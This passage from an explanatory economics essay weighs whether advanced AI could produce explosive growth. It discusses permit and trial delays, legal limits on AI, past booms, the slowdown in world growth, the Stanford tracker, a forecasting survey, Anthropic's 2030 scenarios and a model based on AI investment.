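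Clancy answers that companies have always had these reasons. Over the past century, wages have risen, research spending has grown enormously, and engineers have automated docks, factories and arithmetic, yet US growth has stayed near 2%. Besiroglu replies that earlier machines each did one narrow job, and companies had to rearrange the work around them. General AI could take over many tasks at once with fewer changes, and spending on chips could replace some of the ingenuity that automation used to require. Evidence from the past century can't settle this disagreement, because no machine of that kind existed.

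In *Beware arguments from cost disease*, Coey (2025) argues that AI could transform large sectors and greatly raise living standards even if slow sectors held back total GDP growth.

### Permits, reorganisation and trials

Some delays would remain even if machines did all the work. Suppose an automated economy could grow at a rate of 1 per year, but every new plant first had to wait for a permit or a connection to the electricity grid. The equation for construction delays, g = k·e^(−gL), also applies to this wait. A five-year wait lowers growth to 30% a year, and a ten-year wait lowers it to 19%. The wait would have to be about 117 years to lower growth to 3%.

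Slow approval reduces growth a great deal but can't hold it down to today's rate, as long as officials eventually approve everything. A fixed quota limits growth much more. If a grid operator can connect new supply equal to 5% of today's total each year, electricity supply grows by 5% at first but by only 3.3% after ten years, because the same addition becomes a smaller part of the total. Officials could use AI to process applications faster, and companies could build their own power stations, but both depend on what the law allows.

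Companies also need time to reorganise. Jones notes that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. Over 50 years, even a 27-fold rise in output means average growth of only 6.8% a year, and a doubling means 1.4%. Competition should shorten the delay, since a company that adopts AI in five years can undercut one that takes fifty. This argument also holds under partial automation, provided early adopters have lower costs.

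Full automation can't remove a delay that comes from the thing being tested. Suppose a drug takes one year to design and five years to test on patients. If AI designs it instantly, the process still takes five years. Machines could run thousands of trials at once, so each five-year round might bring much larger gains, but the next round would still have to wait five years for the results. Such delays matter most in medicine. A factory can test a new welding robot in days, so slow trials need not prevent rapid growth in machinery.

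### Law and deliberate limits on AI

Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways governments could limit the economic effects of AI: restricting the largest training runs, requiring human supervision in places such as courts and hospitals, and using copyright law to keep data from developers. A rule that reserves a task for people makes it a weak link even if a machine could do it better. If the law reserved tasks that account for 5% of spending and everything else became unlimited, output would rise 3.6-fold with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 and 20-fold with 0.5, by Jones and Tonetti's formula. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improved at the reserved tasks. The reply that full automation leaves no slow human task therefore holds only if machines are legally allowed to do every task as well as able to do it.

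Restrictions on training would become harder to enforce over time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates implying that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall tenfold in two and a half to four and a half years, so a limit that stopped a dangerous system today would soon have to cover much smaller computers. The human brain shows that human-level intelligence can run on very little power and data, so governments might eventually need extremely intrusive surveillance to enforce it.

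Competition between countries also discourages restraint, because if one country holds back, others can gain economic and military power by going ahead. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power stations. Arms control slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop it. They also point to England, which banned exports of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left illegally. Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But England was trying to keep a technology from its rivals while using it freely at home, so its failure is weaker evidence of what would happen if all the leading countries agreed to limit a technology because they feared it.

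The economic version of the competition reply is much stronger under full automation. If AI raises output by 19% over 20 years, a country that bans it falls behind its rivals by less than 1% a year, which voters might accept for the sake of safety or jobs. If full automation lets the rivals double their output every year, their economies are about a thousand times larger after a decade. Military competition could force a country to allow AI much earlier, since AI that adds little to GDP might still win wars.

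Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the rules would have to last for decades and cover most of the world. They also complain that many objections to explosive growth include no numbers, so nobody can tell whether a bottleneck would limit growth to 3% or 300%. Jones and Tonetti have since estimated the effect of slow tasks, but there are still no estimates for slow institutions.

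The Foundation for American Innovation objects that today's institutions couldn't survive growth of 30% a year, and that predicting such growth means also predicting mass violations of property rights and a change of regime. In its view, China's growth of 10% a year is a poor precedent because China was catching up from a low base. Even if the objection is right, it leaves open whether institutions would prevent such growth or be destroyed by it. Governments might act sooner after a disaster. Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI but speed up its dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

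## What the evidence so far says about the disagreements

The three views of growth under advanced AI differ on four points: whether machines can do every task, how short generation times can become, how much output people will reinvest and how much governments will let them build, and which measure of output to use. No economy has yet run without workers, so the evidence on all four is indirect and comes from past booms, current statistics and forecasts.

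### What would settle each disagreement

The most telling sign that labor no longer limits growth would be supply chains that spend almost nothing on it. If mines, steelworks and chip factories all ran without staff, the economy could grow as fast as machines could build more machines. Soaring wages in a few jobs that companies still couldn't automate, such as wiring buildings, would be a sign that slow tasks were holding back growth, as Jones and Tonetti expect.

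We will need several doublings before we can judge from their lengths how far generation times can shrink. Successive doublings that take four years, two years, one year and six months would suggest continuing acceleration, while four, two, two and two years would suggest a plateau. The first two doublings may look the same in both cases, because growth also speeds up at the start of Binder's transition model.

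Slow growth could mean that machines aren't very productive or that something stops people from building more of them. The return on new automated factories would help tell these apart. If a factory earned back its cost in two years and the economy still grew by only 4% a year, the obstacle would probably be permits, saving or demand. If new factories earned only ordinary returns, low productivity would be the more likely explanation.

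The right measure of output depends on what people want to know, so data can't settle which one to use, but they can show how much the choice matters. If electricity, steel and machinery doubled every two years while real GDP grew by 5% a year, Binder could be right about physical production and Trammell could be right that new products pull down average growth. If all these series grew at similar rates, the choice of measure would matter much less.

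### Past episodes of fast growth

According to BEA figures, US real GDP grew by 17.7% in 1941, 18.9% in 1942 and 17.0% in 1943. Output rose by 64% in three years, a pace that would double it in a little over four. The war shows that a determined government can quickly change what a rich economy produces, which supports those who think military competition could push investment up. But the growth relied on unemployed people finding work, women joining the workforce and longer hours. Much of the output was weapons, which can't be used to produce more goods, and GDP fell by 11.6% in 1946. Statisticians also had to estimate the value of tanks and bombers, which had no ordinary market price.

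The East Asian booms were slower but lasted much longer. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate that China's income per person rose tenfold between 1990 and 2020, an average of 8% a year. Their rough figures for Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are eight- to thirteenfold over 25 to 30 years, although Japan's is measured from 1945, when its economy was in ruins. China's fastest official growth in total GDP since its reforms began was about 15%, in 1984, which is half the threshold for explosive growth. These countries could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had developed, and move farm workers into factories. An automated world economy would have no richer economy to copy and would not need farm workers to staff its factories.

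Guyana easily passed the threshold in 2022, when its official growth rate was 62.3%. Most of that growth came from offshore oil, while the rest of the economy grew by 11.5%. A second production vessel started pumping in February, so most of its first twelve months fell within the same calendar year.

Guyana has fewer than a million people, so one oil project can transform its GDP. Foreign companies brought in the capital and the vessels, which were built abroad. The world as a whole can't import machines and has to build its own. Guyana's record therefore shows how high a published one-year figure can go, but it doesn't show how quickly machines can reproduce.

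### Whether growth has already peaked

The longer record of world growth shows a slowdown. In *The future of growth*, an essay on his website, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) points out that the world economy grew by about 6% in 1965 and now grows by about 3% a year, even though it has doubled three times since 1965. It has doubled four times since 1955, when growth was slightly below 6%. Output in 1955 was $5,430 billion in 1990 dollars, and sixteen times that is just under $87,000 billion, about what the world produces now.

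Vinding argues that in earlier history, growth was always faster after the economy had doubled three or four times, apart from rare fluctuations. He considers the recent fall in the growth rate, by nearly half over that many doublings, unprecedented, so the fastest growth in history may have come between about 1960 and 1980. He gives this a "non-trivial" probability but doesn't call it the most likely reading. He also accepts that growth could speed up again, as Hanson expects. Hanson extrapolated from earlier changes in the pace of growth and predicted a new era in which the economy doubles every seven to sixteen days.

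Vinding's other argument doesn't depend on recent figures. Physical limits prevent growth from continuing at today's rate for more than a few thousand years, while civilisation could last for a trillion years. On that scale, the peak must be close to the present, whether it was fifty years ago or is a century away.

In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* (2021), Vinding uses the slowdown in growth as evidence against Roodman's model. Actual growth was nearly always towards the top of the model's predicted range between 1600 and 1970, but it was always towards the bottom between 1980 and 2019, and the fit was getting worse. Some of his supporting evidence now looks weaker. He wrote that the rapid growth in computing power used in the largest AI training runs seemed to have ended in 2018, but the capacity of the world's AI chips has since been doubling in less than a year.

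Those who expect growth to accelerate again say it slowed because the feedback loop between output and population broke, as does the study that Open Philanthropy published. World population growth fell from roughly 2% a year in the late 1960s to less than 1% now, which accounts for about a third of the fall in economic growth from 6% to 3%. The slowdown is therefore good evidence against extending Roodman's curve as if nothing had changed, but much weaker evidence about an economy that could build its own workers.

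Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from a similar record in *Hyperbolic growth*. He lists how long each doubling of world output took, starting from the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20 and then more than 20. He argues that if history is measured in doublings instead of years, about half of it belongs to the rapid accelerations around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Slower stretches are common too, so the recent one doesn't show that acceleration has ended.

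His figures come from a version of DeLong's estimates that makes no allowance for new kinds of goods. The fastest doubling in that version took the 15 years to 1975, which works out to 4.7% a year, well below Vinding's 6%. The size of the peak depends on the measure, but growth slows afterwards in both accounts.

Christiano also sketches a future in which a ten-year doubling ends in 2035 and the one-year doubling ends in 2043, but he says he has little idea whether the acceleration would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. If it began in 2025, growth would have to average 7.2% a year until 2035, more than twice the present rate. He and Vinding are both generalising from about ten doublings, the earliest of which are based on guesses.

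### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks 12 indicators in US data to look for signs of AI-driven growth. Three come from a list of six that Nordhaus proposed for detecting an approaching singularity, in his looser sense of the word. These three are faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock.

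The researchers left out Nordhaus's other three. They consider estimates of how easily capital replaces labour too hard to keep current, and they have no regular data yet on productivity gains that the national accounts miss. They also doubt his expectation that capital would rise relative to output. Suppose an economy has capital worth three years of its output. Even if it invests all its output, its capital can grow by only a third in a year. To grow faster, it needs more output per unit of capital, which means a lower ratio of capital to output.

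For each indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allow for swings that last several periods. They then simulate thousands of paths the indicator could have taken after 2019 if its underlying level had stayed at the trend's 2010 value, and compare these with the average of the latest year's data. An average higher than at least 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence of an AI-driven transformation, and one higher than at least 95% counts as strong evidence. An average in the lowest 20% counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else counts as neutral. The table gives the readings for 1 July 2026.

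| Reading | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; labour productivity growth; total factor productivity growth; capital's share of the electronics supply chain; the highest such share in any industry; growth in energy use |

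The two strong readings don't show a recent break. The researchers describe both indicators as following their historical upward trends, and capital's share of income was rising long before companies used modern AI. Because the simulations start from the 2010 level, an indicator that has kept rising since then can end up far above them. The researchers chose this method so that a continuing trend would count as evidence.

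Even if nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the 12 indicators would be expected to give mild or strong readings by chance. Six do, but three of those measure overlapping aspects of information technology. The reading for real interest rates also changed recently, having been neutral in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's earlier version. The researchers see no decisive evidence of a transformation.

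The supply-chain indicators bear most directly on whether machines can reproduce without people. Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker pays $30 to workers, keeps $30 for the owners of its equipment and spends $40 on parts. If the parts supplier divides its $40 equally between workers and owners, capital's share of the price is 50%. A share of 100% would mean that no workers remain anywhere in the chain. In electronics, capital's share is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is lower than it was earlier this century. So the data show no movement yet towards the kind of economy Binder describes.

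Low interest rates are weak evidence against fast growth. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher rates before a boom. But Wachter and Wachter calculate that, with moderate aversion to risk, even a dramatic boom would raise the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point. People who are unsure whether the boom will come still want safe assets, which holds the rate down.

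### What economists and forecasters expect

The tracker is designed to detect growth that has already begun. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) instead reports survey forecasts of the US economy over the next 25 years. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI companies and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026).

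Respondents first gave unconditional forecasts, allowing for everything they thought might happen. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% growth a year, compared with official and private forecasts of about 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. Respondents then forecast growth under three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, robots can help in any home or factory, and the machines are as cheap and reliable as the people they replace.

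Even in the rapid scenario, economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, and experts as a whole about 4%. These are annualised rates for the period around 2050, so they don't show how fast growth might be in any earlier year. Economists put the chance of the rapid scenario at 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

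The survey partly supports Binder's view that economists who forecast low growth don't expect full automation. Its rapid scenario covers most tasks but not all, and economists expect 55% of adults to still be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62% now.

But Karger and colleagues also find that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Better AI alone may therefore not lead them to agree. For example, someone who expects permits and habits to slow growth could keep the same forecast even after seeing a robot run a factory.

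The forecasts deserve limited weight because nobody has a long record of predicting growth 25 years ahead, and none of the respondents has seen an economy with the machines the scenario describes. The economists' answers also varied much more when they assumed rapid progress than in their unconditional forecasts.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

A higher figure comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September by the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The paper works out how different rates of AI progress would affect the US economy by 2030. It attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios. Charles Jones also coauthored work with Tonetti that gives much slower growth over the same years.

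| Scenario | GDP in 2030 compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Modest change | 1.6% higher |
| Substantial change | 8.3% higher |
| Extreme change | 32% higher |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Almost all of the 32% GDP gain comes after 2027. That averages just under 10% a year over three years, so growth at the end is well above the average for the boom. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

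The calculation stops while growth is still high, so the 15% isn't a peak rate. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because their model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics. It also leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, and physical tasks hold research back, so faster innovation raises labour productivity by less than 1% by 2030. A singularity is impossible in the model by construction, so the model's results aren't evidence against one.

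In the model, growth can far exceed today's rate even when some tasks remain slow. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, low enough for the tasks that AI can't do to hold output back. Growth still reaches 15% because of the assumption that AI spreads through cognitive work within a few years.

Job data can't yet show which scenario the US is in. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found falling employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it wasn't strongly linked to whether companies had adopted AI. Korinek and colleagues note that the small effects so far are consistent with both a modest scenario and the first stage of an extreme one.

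### What AI investment implies

Wachter and Wachter start from what companies spend, not what AI can do. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. It is projected to reach $755 billion in 2026, based on company guidance and analysts' figures, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. The total for 2024–27 is $2,452 billion.

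They assume that the companies expect at least to break even, and that the capital worth owning rises in proportion to AI's productivity. Before the boom, the companies' capital was worth about $620 billion, a quarter of which wore out each year. Suppose productivity rises by a factor of m. The companies then replace a year's wear on the old capital, expand the stock m-fold and replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

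620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m) = 2,452

The solution is m = 2.69, so the spending makes sense only if AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. Because AI was only about 3% of the economy beforehand, this adds 5.4% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. One more jump raises the gain to 19.7%, and two raise it to 58.2%. They call the last case "singularity", although output stays finite. They chose 50% to represent maximum uncertainty and didn't estimate it from data.

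The investment figures are evidence of what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may be wrong, as they were about fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, or may each be building for customers that only one company can win. The spending is also evidence of how much output people will reinvest. At its 2026 level, it equals 2.4% of US GDP, up from 0.6% in 2022, though some of it takes place abroad. In Binder's calculation with consumption, the economy reinvests about half of its output after replacing worn-out capital.

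The forecasts cover such different intervals that their headline numbers are hard to compare.

| Forecast for the US | Condition | Interval | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, median of each group | None | Annual rate | 2.5% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Annualised rate by 2050 | 3.5% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | AI does almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | Annual rate reached by 2030 | 15% |
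| Wachter and Wachter, "singularity" | Further jumps in 2029 and 2030 | Seven years, 2024–2030 | 58% in total from AI |
| Wachter and Wachter, long run | A 4% chance of a jump each year | Average over many years | About 7% a year |

Wachter and Wachter divide the 58% gain by seven to get 8.3% a year, but the compound annual rate is 6.8%. Growth in the fastest year would be higher than either figure, because most of the gain comes from the jumps near the end. If all of the gain beyond the first 5.4% came in 2029 and 2030, growth from AI would average about 22% a year over those two years.

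The gap is even wider in their long-run forecast, where growth averages about 7% a year but reaches 93% in the fastest year. They derive the 4% chance of a jump from share prices, which by their reckoning imply that dividends will grow by about 7% a year. Most years have no jump. But once AI makes up nearly the whole economy, a jump raises output by 93% in its first year and by another 39% in the next, if companies can adjust their capital without delay.
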